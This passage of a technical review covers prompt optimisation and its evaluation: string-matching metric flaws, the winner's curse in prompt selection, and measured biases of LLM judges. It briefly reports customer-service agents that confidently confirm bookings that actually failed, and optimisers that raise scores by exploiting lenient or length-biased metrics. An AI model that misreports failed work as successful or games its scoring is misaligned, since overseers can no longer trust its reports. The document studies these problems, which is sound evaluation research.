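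These gains can still be valuable. A user is better off with an answer than with nothing, and software that reads the box needs a consistent format. Average response time also fell from 65.9 to 45.8 seconds, and average output fell from 1,104 to 727 tokens. But a student who wants to see the working would be worse off with GEPA's prompt.

In the same experiment with another target model, Qwen3.8-27B, exact match rose from 0.828 to 0.904. Responses were again faster, but the long new prompt increased total token use per response by 63%. Giummarra and colleagues do not claim that Qwen's reasoning improved, and without a similar audit it is unclear how much of the gain came from better mathematics.

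### When the form of the answer is inconsistent

The reference answers in MATH-500 follow conventions that a prompt can state, but those in HotpotQA vary in form. Some include a qualifier, as in "8,211 at the 2010 census", and others would give only the number. If only the output or only the reference includes this qualifier, token F1 is 0.4, although both answers are right.

Giummarra and colleagues also ran SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of advice placed before the prompt. With DeepSeek as the target model, SkillOpt adopted advice to include such qualifiers after F1 rose by 0.8 points on the selection set. On the held-out set, F1 fell from 81.5 to 75.3. Answers had become longer, which the metric penalises, though other parts of the advice may have contributed to the drop. GEPA's prompt for the same task contained a similar rule, but its F1 hardly changed.

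### A lenient checker can hide a broken format

A scoring program that is less strict about format avoids many false failures but gives the optimiser no reason to preserve the format. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, using HotpotQA with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model. The seed prompt instructed the model to output only a single JSON object. The metric took the first JSON object anywhere in the output and applied exact match to the answer inside it.

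GEPA raised exact match from 19.3% to 53.6%, and MIPROv2 and TextGrad also made large gains. The optimised prompts nearly always kept the JSON instruction, but they led the model to write its reasoning first. With outputs limited to 200 tokens, 27.5% of responses under GEPA's prompts ended before an answer. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, every response contained an answer and exact match rose to 62.2%. But 38.9% of responses still put reasoning before the JSON, so software that expects only JSON would fail on them.

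The reasoning may well have helped the model answer, so a stricter metric can lower accuracy. When Han and Kim gave zero to any output that broke a requirement, including the JSON rule, the share of strictly valid outputs under GEPA's prompts rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, but exact match fell by 6 points. MIPROv2 made no progress under this scoring and returned the seed prompt every time. More than 90% of the seed prompt's outputs broke the JSON rule, mostly by adding formatting marks around the object, so almost everything scored zero.

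### A contract metric that rejected good extracts

Overlap thresholds cause a different problem when the right answer is a long passage. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system for reviewing contracts, in which a model had to quote the text that broke a rule. A quotation passed if its Jaccard overlap with the passage a human reviewer had flagged was at least 0.50.

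The metric failed some extracts that human readers judged correct. Some quoted only the operative sentence and left out the boilerplate before it, while others used an ellipsis to shorten a long provision, as human reviewers also do. Suppose the reviewer flagged 50 different words and the model quotes only the 20 that matter. The overlap is 20/50, or 0.40, so the extract fails. Its token F1 would be 0.57, enough to pass at the same threshold.

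The rule also allows too much padding. If the model quotes all 50 words and adds 50 irrelevant ones, the overlap is exactly 0.50 and the extract passes. Optimising against this rule can therefore favour prompts that tell the model to quote at length, even if reviewers would prefer a short extract. Most of the system's compliance test suites had only 16 to 19 cases, so each false failure lowered the pass rate by five or six percentage points.

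### How well string matching agrees with people

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared string matching, LLM judges and human grading on the same 1,288 answers, which eight models gave to questions about supplied texts. The correlation with human grades was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.85 for the best LLM judge. The best F1 threshold tried raised the correlation for token F1 only to 0.45. One model had no exact matches in the sample, partly because it wrote answers such as "93.5%" where the reference was "93.5".

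*ListQA* (2026) also compared an LLM judge with ROUGE, a word-overlap score, on short factual items. Human graders marked 3,313 items from lists that models had written. The judge agreed with them on 92.8% of items, more often than a pass threshold on ROUGE did.

How well word overlap works depends partly on whether it is used to rank whole systems or grade single answers. *CUS-QA* (2025), which covers questions about local knowledge, reports correlations above 0.85 between overlap scores and human judgement when it compares systems by their average results on text questions. The paper suggests this is because many of the answers are names. On individual answers, LLM judges did better than overlap scores.

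An optimiser uses both kinds of comparison. It chooses the final prompt by average score, but DSPy's BootstrapFewShot accepts or rejects demonstrations one at a time, and GEPA's first check uses only a few examples. Even the averages may be less reliable than the CUS-QA figures suggest, because candidate prompts for a single model often differ mainly in the format of the answers they produce, and string matching is especially sensitive to format.

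An LLM judge can be less accurate than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *Not One Belief* also tried a judge, but kept string matching as its main score because the judge failed a validation test set in advance.

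### When these rules are good enough

String matching works well when a question has one short answer, or a few variants that someone can list, and the prompt specifies the answer's format. Categories, dates, names and numbers often qualify. For the shop's question, adding "four weeks" to the accepted answers removes one false failure, and requiring the whole output to match removes the false pass.

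A programmatic check is also the right measure when the format is the requirement. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested whether Llama 3 8B would return pure JSON with the required fields. The model passed 0 of 30 cases with a minimal prompt and 28 of 30 with a prompt that spelled out the output rules. On a separate task of answering from supplied sources, the same change lowered passes from 19 to 16. The checks for that task looked for citation marks and expected words, and Commey notes that these cannot prove that the sources support the answer.

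Even for closed answers, someone should read a sample of the failures before optimisation starts and fix the checker if it has marked many correct answers wrong. With a keyword or overlap rule, the sample should include passes too. After optimisation, the most informative outputs are those whose score changed between the seed prompt and the winner. There may be few of these, and the DeepSeek experiment on MATH-500 had only 22. Rescoring both prompts with a more lenient checker also helps. If most of the gain disappears, the winning prompt mainly gets the model to use the format the original checker accepts.

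## Why the winning prompt's score is too high

Even when a metric grades every answer correctly, the winning prompt's score is on average too high. An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring prompt tends to pick one that happened to suit the selection set, and that luck does not carry over to new examples. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

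### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Suppose the online shop has four prompts, each of which would sort half of all customers' messages correctly. The shop tries them on 16 messages, and they get 7, 9, 6 and 10 right. It keeps the fourth prompt and records its accuracy as 62.5%, although its true accuracy is 50%.

The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the true value. For a prompt with true accuracy $p$ and a selection set of $n$ messages, it is

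$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p=0.5$ and $n=16$, this comes to 12.5 percentage points. One prompt's score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the best of four is usually too high. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, so that one prompt's luck has no connection with another's. The expected score of the best of $K$ equally good prompts is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}]=p+\kappa_K\,\sigma$$

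where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two prompts, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. The table shows how many points too high the best score is on average.

| Equally good prompts | 16 messages | 64 messages | 256 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 16 | 22 | 11 | 6 |

The seed prompt's score does not have this bias, because nobody chose that prompt for its score. On average, the measured gain is therefore too high by the same amount as the winner's score. Scoring prompts on more examples reduces this error but does not remove systematic errors in the metric, such as an LLM judge's preference for long answers.

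In practice, the errors are rarely independent, because candidates are usually scored on the same examples and rewrites of one instruction give the same answer to most of them. If the 16 messages are unusually easy, all four scores rise together and no prompt gains an advantage. When the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the second term becomes $\kappa_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected error for the shop's four prompts falls from 13 points to 9.

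Real differences in quality also reduce the error, because the best prompt then wins partly on merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real:

$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies. If $s$ is 7 points and the shop has 16 messages, the highest-scoring of four prompts will appear to lead the average by about 15 points, of which 3.5 are real. With 256 messages, the apparent lead is about 8 points, of which 6.6 are real. In Hu and Tang's data, the real share of the lead with 16 examples ranged from 1% to 51%.

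### A loop that keeps whatever scores higher

In October 2026, Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in a simple optimiser. In each of 20 rounds, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters read its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The program kept the best new version if it beat the current instruction on the selection set (greedy acceptance). The tasks were GSM8K, Banking77 with all 77 categories, and TREC, where the model sorts questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they ask for. All three tasks used fixed scoring rules instead of a judge.

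The main study had 336 runs, with hypotheses and tests written down beforehand and results measured on 600 held-out examples. The mistakes shown to the proposer came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives averages over eight runs with greedy acceptance. The gap is the final prompt's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy. The real gain is its improvement over the seed prompt on the held-out set.

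| Model and task | Gap, 16 examples | Gap, 256 examples | Real gain, 16 examples | Real gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 examples and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The difference was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. The larger set also led to better prompts on TREC, but had no clear effect on GSM8K. On Banking77, the loop with 16 examples raised its selection score by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

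This is partly because most new prompts were worse than the ones they would replace. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out set. On TREC, at least 75% of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence seed prompt. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task.

Accepting only the candidates that appear to help overstates their gains more when most candidates are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the standard error of the measured change is also 5 points. The rewrite will appear to help about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages about 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points above the true change.

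These errors build up when the program reuses the same selection set. With 16 examples, the overstatement averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the last ten. But the current prompt's inflated score also makes it harder for later prompts to replace it, which may block some harmful changes as well as some useful ones. Drawing new examples every round, as Promptbreeder does, removes this effect. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried this, with three runs, the loop accepted twice as many changes, and its real gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when it reused the same examples.

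The problem is worse for someone who already has a good prompt. Hu and Tang also started the loop from a competent instruction, with the newer Qwen3.5-4B as both proposer and target model. Over eight runs with 16 selection examples, the TREC score rose by an average of 14.8 points on the selection set but fell by 1.5 on the held-out set. The Banking77 score rose by 11.7 points on the selection set and 0.2 on the held-out set. Four of the eight runs were added after the first results were known, but they showed the same pattern as the first four.

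### The same error in GEPA, MIPROv2 and other optimisers

Hu and Tang then ran GEPA and MIPROv2 with Qwen3.5-4B as the target model and Qwen3.8-27B as the proposer. GEPA had 1,000 rollouts per run, and MIPROv2 tried 24 combinations, choosing only among instructions. The figures are in percentage points, each averaged over five runs.

| Optimiser and task | Selection examples | Gain on the selection set | Gain on the held-out set |
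|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with 16 examples, GEPA's selection scores overstated the gain over the seed prompt by 19.6 points, making it look about twice as large as it was. About 14 of those points came from the winner's inflated score. The other 5 or 6 came from the seed prompt, which happened to do worse on the small selection sets than on the held-out examples. These figures do not cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which Agrawal and colleagues measured on separate test questions.

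A larger selection set made GEPA's scores more accurate but did not detectably raise its real gains. With 256 examples, checking one prompt used a quarter of the 1,000 rollouts, so GEPA found only three candidates. In longer runs of 2,250 rollouts, it kept 91 prompts with 16 examples and 9 with 256, and the real gains on TREC were about the same (18.5 and 19.0 points). With 16 examples, the wider search seems to have made up for the less accurate selection, but the overstatement had grown to 26.5 points.

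MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same list of instructions with either selection set, but the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC. Several instructions can also tie for first place when the set has only 16 examples. In three of the ten small-set runs, six to nine instructions tied for first, and MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt because it was first on the list.

*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in its own optimiser, which lets users protect parts of a prompt from editing. In one set of runs on SST-5, the film-review task, accuracy on the selection set rose from 54.0% to 59.9%. On the test set, the seed prompt scored 56.2% and the chosen prompt 56.3%, so almost none of the 5.9-point gain carried over. These were not the runs behind the paper's main benchmark results.

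SPLICE scores each prompt once and keeps that score while the prompt stays in the pool. It also never replaces the top-scoring prompt with a lower-scoring one. The best selection score therefore cannot fall during a run, and Acharya and colleagues warn against treating a rise in that score as an estimate of improvement on new examples.

The overstatement is smaller when an optimiser tries few prompts. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, used GPT-5 to revise prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, with at most three revisions per run. Their selection sets had only 14 to 32 examples, but the average gain across 17 revised prompts was 7.9 points on the selection set and 5.2 on the test set. But three of the twelve prompts that beat the seed on the selection set did worse than the seed on the test set.

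### Stricter rules for accepting a prompt

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before replacing the current prompt. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that works like a series of bets:

1. The program runs the current prompt and the new one on the same example. If both are right or both are wrong, it moves on to the next.
2. Otherwise, it bets half its money on the new prompt being the one that is right. It starts with 1 unit, and each bet multiplies the total by 1.5 or 0.5.
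3. It accepts the new prompt as soon as it has 20 units. If the examples run out first, it keeps the current prompt.

If $E$ is the amount of money and $w$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, each bet changes the amount to

$$E\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}(2w-1)\right)$$

When the new prompt is no better than the old one, the bets are at best fair and the expected amount never exceeds 1 unit, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. This limit applies to each decision separately, so a long run can still accept several useless prompts. The limit also assumes one fixed candidate and fresh examples. Hu and Tang point out that it no longer holds if the candidate is first picked as the best of several, or if the examples are reused.

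ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 selection examples. In one experiment, the seed prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement among many doubtful edits. On GSM8K, greedy acceptance made three or more edits per run, and 30 to 42% of them did not help on 120 separate problems. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. A conventional paired test with a fixed number of examples did equally well.

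In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the target model's answers varied from run to run. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE averaged fewer than one. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy and the largest lost nothing overall. The experiments used only three to five runs per setting and one family of models.

Because PACE is this cautious, it can miss real improvements. It needs at least eight more wins than losses to accept a prompt, which a set of 16 examples rarely provides. When Hu and Tang tested it on single decisions with 16 fresh examples, it accepted almost nothing. Mainly for that reason, accuracy rose by an average of 0.02 points per decision, whereas it fell by 0.47 points with greedy acceptance.

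They did not test PACE itself over whole runs, but they tried a similar test with a different betting rule, using three runs per setting. On TREC with 16 examples, this test accepted no candidate prompts, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 examples, the test gained 16.0 points and greedy acceptance gained 17.8. On Banking77, the test again accepted no candidates. This was better than greedy acceptance, which lost 5.4 points with 16 examples, though only 0.6 points in the later pre-registered runs.

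The pre-registered study tested three other cautious rules, and none reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. One picked a candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 examples, it ended 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance on average, a difference that could be due to chance. A standard significance test ended further behind on TREC, by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. Strict rules are therefore a poor choice for a rough seed prompt, whose first rewrite may bring a large gain. They make more sense for a prompt that already works well, where a harmful change is the greater risk.

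### Measuring the result after the search

It is also possible to leave the search alone and correct the score that people report. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, introduce a method for this called SIREN:

1. When the search ends, SIREN freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a pool of examples that the optimiser has not used.
2. It splits the pool at random into two halves.
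3. It scores the prompts on one half and gives higher weights to those with higher scores.
4. It uses these weights to average the prompts' scores on the other half.
5. It repeats this for ten random splits, averages the results and calculates a confidence interval.

Zhang and colleagues tried SIREN with eleven open models on university-level mathematics and law questions, using DSPy and a random search to find the prompts. They compared it with scoring the whole shortlist on the pool and reporting the highest score. On average, the highest score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's estimates were within about 0.2 points of it.

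These figures may overstate how well SIREN works for someone who plans to use only the best prompt. The reference value applies SIREN's own weighting to the same scores, with many more random splits, so SIREN's estimates should be close to it. By default, the weighting also gives a prompt with 40% accuracy only about 11% more weight than one with 30%, so the result is close to the average of the shortlist.

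Another method in the same experiments gives that person a more useful comparison. It picks the single best prompt on one part of the pool and scores it on the rest. The highest score on the whole pool was 0.7 to 0.9 points above this estimate. SIREN also leaves the choice of prompt to the user, so it can correct an inflated score but can't fix a search that picked the wrong prompt.

The simplest remedy is a small audit set that plays no part in the search. Hu and Tang used 64 such examples to score only two prompts, the seed and the one the loop had reached after 19 rounds. This took 128 rollouts, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection examples uses to score candidates. Across 151 runs with 16 selection examples, the gain measured on the selection set was 10.8 points too high on average. The audit removed this bias and cut the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7.

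An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average real gain in those runs, which was 6.2 points. Doubling the audit set reduced the error to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred examples. The audit examples also have to stay hidden from the proposer. When Mitra and Mahmud deliberately included test examples in the feedback, accuracy on those examples reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the examples were withheld.

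### Answers that change in both directions

A new prompt usually fixes some answers and breaks others, and the change in accuracy shows only the difference between the number fixed and the number broken. Mitra and Mahmud counted both on five benchmarks. Some of their results on held-out questions follow.

| Benchmark and target model | Questions | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
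| Hearsay (legal evidence), GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Hearsay (legal evidence), GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |

In the two Hearsay experiments, 17 and 13 answers changed, but the net change was only one answer in each. In five of the nine combinations of benchmark and target model, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change. Each combination was run only once, so repeating the optimisation could give different counts.

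The number of changed answers also determines how precisely a held-out set can measure a gain. If $C$ answers change and the net change is $N$ out of $n$, the standard error of the gain is

$$\frac{\sqrt{C-N^2/n}}{n}$$

For GPT-4o-mini on Hearsay, accuracy fell by 2.0 points with a standard error of 8.4, so the result is too uncertain to tell whether the new prompt is better or worse. For GPT-4.1 Mini on IFBench, the gain is 23.8 points with a standard error of 8.1, which is much stronger evidence of improvement.

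The shop can do the same calculation for candidate B, which got 39 of the 50 held-out messages right, compared with 31 for the seed prompt. The gain is 16 points, with a standard error of about 7 if B fixed 11 of the seed prompt's wrong answers and broke 3 of its right ones. B is probably better, but its real advantage could be anywhere from a few points to nearly 30.

Mitra and Mahmud tested whether the proposer could use this information too. After each revision, they showed it which answers the last change had fixed or broken. On Hearsay, this reduced the number of changed answers on the training examples by about 40%, with similar net gains, but did not improve test accuracy.

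## LLM judges as scorers: how they work and what biases have been measured

Hu and Tang could measure the effect of luck because they scored their tasks with fixed rules. Nobody can write such rules for judging the quality of a summary or a reply to a complaint, so developers often use an LLM judge instead, which adds its own errors to the scores.

### Three ways to ask for a grade

Suppose the online shop now wants the target model to reply to customers. One customer asks, "I sent the coat back two weeks ago. Where is my money?" The staff have noted that the shop issued the refund on Monday and that banks can take five working days. The shop could set up a judge in three ways.

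| Set-up | What the judge reads | What the prompt asks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade against a rubric | The message, the reply and a list of criteria | "Rate the reply from 1 to 5. A 5 answers the question, is polite and makes no promise outside our policy." | A grade of 4 becomes 0.75 |
| Grade against a reference | The message, the reply and the staff's notes | "Does the reply give the same facts as the notes?" | 1 for yes, 0 for no |
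| Choice between two outputs | The message and the replies from two prompts | "Which reply would help this customer more?" | The share of messages on which a prompt's reply wins |

A rubric works for almost any task because it needs no correct answer, but the judge then has to assess whether a statement is true without one. Developers often split a rubric into parts to show what a score stands for. *DesignTaste* (2026), a test of AI-generated visual design, reports separate scores on five dimensions. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), Kong, Tan and colleagues at Netflix use one judge for each of three essential criteria, and each judge returns a pass or a fail with a reason.

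With a reference answer, an LLM judge only has to compare two texts, which can make its scores more accurate. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this on a few mathematics questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that made LLM judges popular. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements with an ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 when it also had a reference solution.

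Choosing between two outputs is often easier than grading one. Commey notes that people tend to agree more with each other when they compare outputs than when they give absolute scores. But a comparison doesn't show whether either output is good enough to send. Comparing every pair also takes more judge calls, since ten candidate prompts form 45 pairs for every message. An optimiser can save calls by comparing each candidate with one fixed baseline, such as the seed prompt.

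Whether a judge compares two outputs or scores each one separately does not always matter much. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models' judgements of AI safety research proposals match those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of pairs when it saw both proposals together. When it scored each proposal separately, from 1 to 5 with two decimal places, its scores agreed with the researchers' choice on 58% of pairs.

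### Measuring agreement with people

To check a judge, people grade a sample of the same outputs and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the verdicts match. A useless judge can still have high raw agreement if most outputs are good. Suppose the shop's staff read 100 replies and accept 90 of them, and two judges then grade the same replies.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
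|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed | 90 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Bad replies failed | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

Judge X passes everything, so it cannot help an optimiser tell a good prompt from a bad one. Cohen's kappa exposes this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge passed the same number of replies at random. The staff pass 90% of replies and judge Y passes 84%, so by chance both would pass 75.6% and both would fail 1.6%. $p_e$ is therefore 0.772, and kappa is 0.128/0.228, or 0.56.

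Kappa still depends on the mix of outputs. If judge Y kept the same error rates on a set of 50 good replies and 50 bad ones, its kappa would be 0.71. Kappa also gives the same weight to a bad reply that passes and a good reply that fails. It is therefore more informative to report both the share of good outputs that the judge passes and the share of bad outputs that it fails.

Kong and colleagues do this for the short texts that tell Netflix viewers why a title might suit them. When they tune their judges, they give the rate for bad outputs three times as much weight as the rate for good ones, because a wrongly accepted text reaches viewers, while a wrongly rejected one is only rewritten or dropped. Failures are rare in practice, and an ordinary sample would have contained very few, so they built a test set of about 900 texts in which some 54% were failures.

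Agreement with people is also limited because people disagree with each other. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of choices, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. These figures helped establish LLM judges as a substitute for human graders, but they average over easy and hard comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two chatbots were close in quality, and nearly always when one was far better.

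People also agree more often when the difference in quality is larger. In the TASTE data, researchers who were confident in their judgements agreed with others on 68% of pairs answering the same research question, and on 83% of pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, though only 18 pairs met that condition. An optimiser often compares two versions of one instruction, whose outputs may be similar in quality. A judge's agreement rate from a comparison of different chatbots can therefore overstate its reliability for prompt optimisation.

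### Where judges do well

LLM judges tend to agree best with people when the question is narrow and the judge has something to compare the output with. Examples discussed earlier are the judges of short factual items in ListQA and the judges of answers about supplied texts.

Kong and colleagues also use a second judge to compare the first judge's reason for rejecting a text with a person's reason. On 300 pairs of reasons, its verdicts matched those of trained raters 98.6% of the time. This raw figure could mislead in the same way as judge X's, because a judge that always answered "same" would also do well if nearly all the pairs gave the same reason. One of the three main judges was also close to its maximum agreement with people before any tuning.

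Drawing on earlier studies, Commey puts the correlation between LLM judges in general and human labels at roughly 0.70 to 0.85. Grading a thousand outputs costs about 10 to 50 dollars with a judge and more than a thousand dollars with people, so an optimiser that needs thousands of scores practically has to use a judge, even if it makes more mistakes than people do.

### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two outputs may favour one because of its position. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same questions. They asked each judge to choose, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

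The problem persists in 2026. Baig and colleagues asked models for the probability that each proposal was better, and swapping their order changed that probability by up to 25 percentage points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks 14 models to choose between two courses of action in 502 engineering and research situations. It also found that many models changed their answers when the options were swapped, so it counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. Under that rule, a model that always picks the first option scores 0% instead of 50%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

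If an optimiser always puts the current prompt's output first, a judge that favours the first position will make it harder for any new prompt to win. Randomising the order turns this bias into noise. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results cancels most of the bias, but doubles the number of judge calls.

Averaging over both orders can't make up for a judge that can't tell the outputs apart. In the TASTE experiments, the models most affected by order also tended to agree with the researchers less often, even after averaging. If a judge's verdict changes with the order on most pairs, the shop should probably treat those pairs as ties.

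### Length

To test for a preference for longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded copy before the original. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time.

GPT-4 did well on obvious repetition, but length still affected the judgements of a later version, GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examined AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a judge to compare chatbots' answers. GPT-4 Turbo answered the questions normally, concisely and at length, and also served as the judge. The long answers beat the normal ones 64% of the time, and the concise answers beat them 23% of the time. When a statistical model was used to estimate the results for answers of equal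 length, the range narrowed to between 42% and 52%.

This experiment resembles prompt optimisation because only the instruction changed. An optimiser with such a judge could raise its score considerably just by adding "answer in detail" to the prompt. Some of the gain may be real, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. But when a customer at the shop asks where their refund is, they probably want two sentences, and the judge's rubric would have to include that preference.

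### The judge's own style

Models also tend to prefer text that they wrote themselves. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They considered the data too limited to establish that the bias was real. Later research found stronger evidence for it, and Kong and colleagues give it as one reason for checking their judges against human labels throughout.

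This bias matters a great deal when a judge ranks different models. It should matter less when an optimiser compares prompts for a single target model, because the same model writes all the outputs. If the judge is also the target model, as it is by default in DSPy when the judge isn't assigned its own model, it may overrate every candidate by a similar amount. The ranking changes only if one prompt brings the outputs closer to the judge's preferred style than another does. A proposer that is the same model as the judge might write such a prompt, for instance by asking for the headings and tone it would use itself.

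### Polished but wrong answers

A judge that cannot check the facts can miss a failure when the agent writes fluently. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that identify the customer, explain a plan and confidently confirm the booking, although it failed. The paper tested judges that read only the transcripts from τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which the final state of a database shows whether the agent succeeded.

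The judge passed 17.3% of the failed attempts with a general-purpose rubric and 11.5% with a rubric tuned on transcripts whose outcomes were known. Three transcripts account for this entire difference and for the difference in overall agreement. That is too few to rule out chance (p = 0.248), so the experiment is better evidence that false passes are common than that the tuned rubric reduces them. The experiment also used a small model (7 billion parameters) as both agent and judge.

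Quinn and colleagues argue that the false-pass rate matters most, because a false pass can put a broken system into service, while a false failure usually leads to one more attempt. On some tasks this rate is far higher than the one they report. In the MATH-500 study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an LLM judge accepted a third of the wrong answers.

### The judge's prompt and repeated runs

A judge is a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts depend on the prompt's wording, like any other output. Baig and colleagues tested their models with no extra background material, with the rubric the researchers had used, with examples of the researchers' preferences, and with both the rubric and the examples.

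| Model | Nothing extra | Rubric | Examples | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

With fewer than a hundred pairs, many of these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that no single prompt suits every judge. The rubric helped Fable 5, while the examples seemed to help Kimi K3 and mislead Opus 5. In their written reasons, models that saw examples often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

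Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, also found that the stability of a judge's scores depended heavily on its prompt template and model, and that stronger reasoning models had no consistent advantage. The shop should therefore keep the judge's model and prompt fixed throughout a run, because scores from before and after a change to either are not comparable.

Even a fixed judge can give different verdicts on the same output. Most models sample their words at random, and Commey points out that answers can vary slightly even with that randomness switched off, because of the way the hardware groups and processes requests. If $q_i$ is the chance that the judge passes output $i$, this variation gives a score based on $n$ outputs a standard error of

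$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i)}}{n}$$

Suppose the shop has 50 replies. The judge always gives the same verdict on 40 of them but is equally likely to pass or fail each of the other ten. This inconsistency alone would typically move the score about 3 points from its average. Grading each reply three times and averaging the results reduces this to under 2 points. Using three times as many messages would reduce both this variation and the variation from the choice of messages, but the target model would have to answer the extra messages too.

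### TASTE: judging research proposals

LLM judges do much worse when the material is hard and people struggle to agree. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the first round of scoring, the researchers' preferences matched one another's only 53% of the time.

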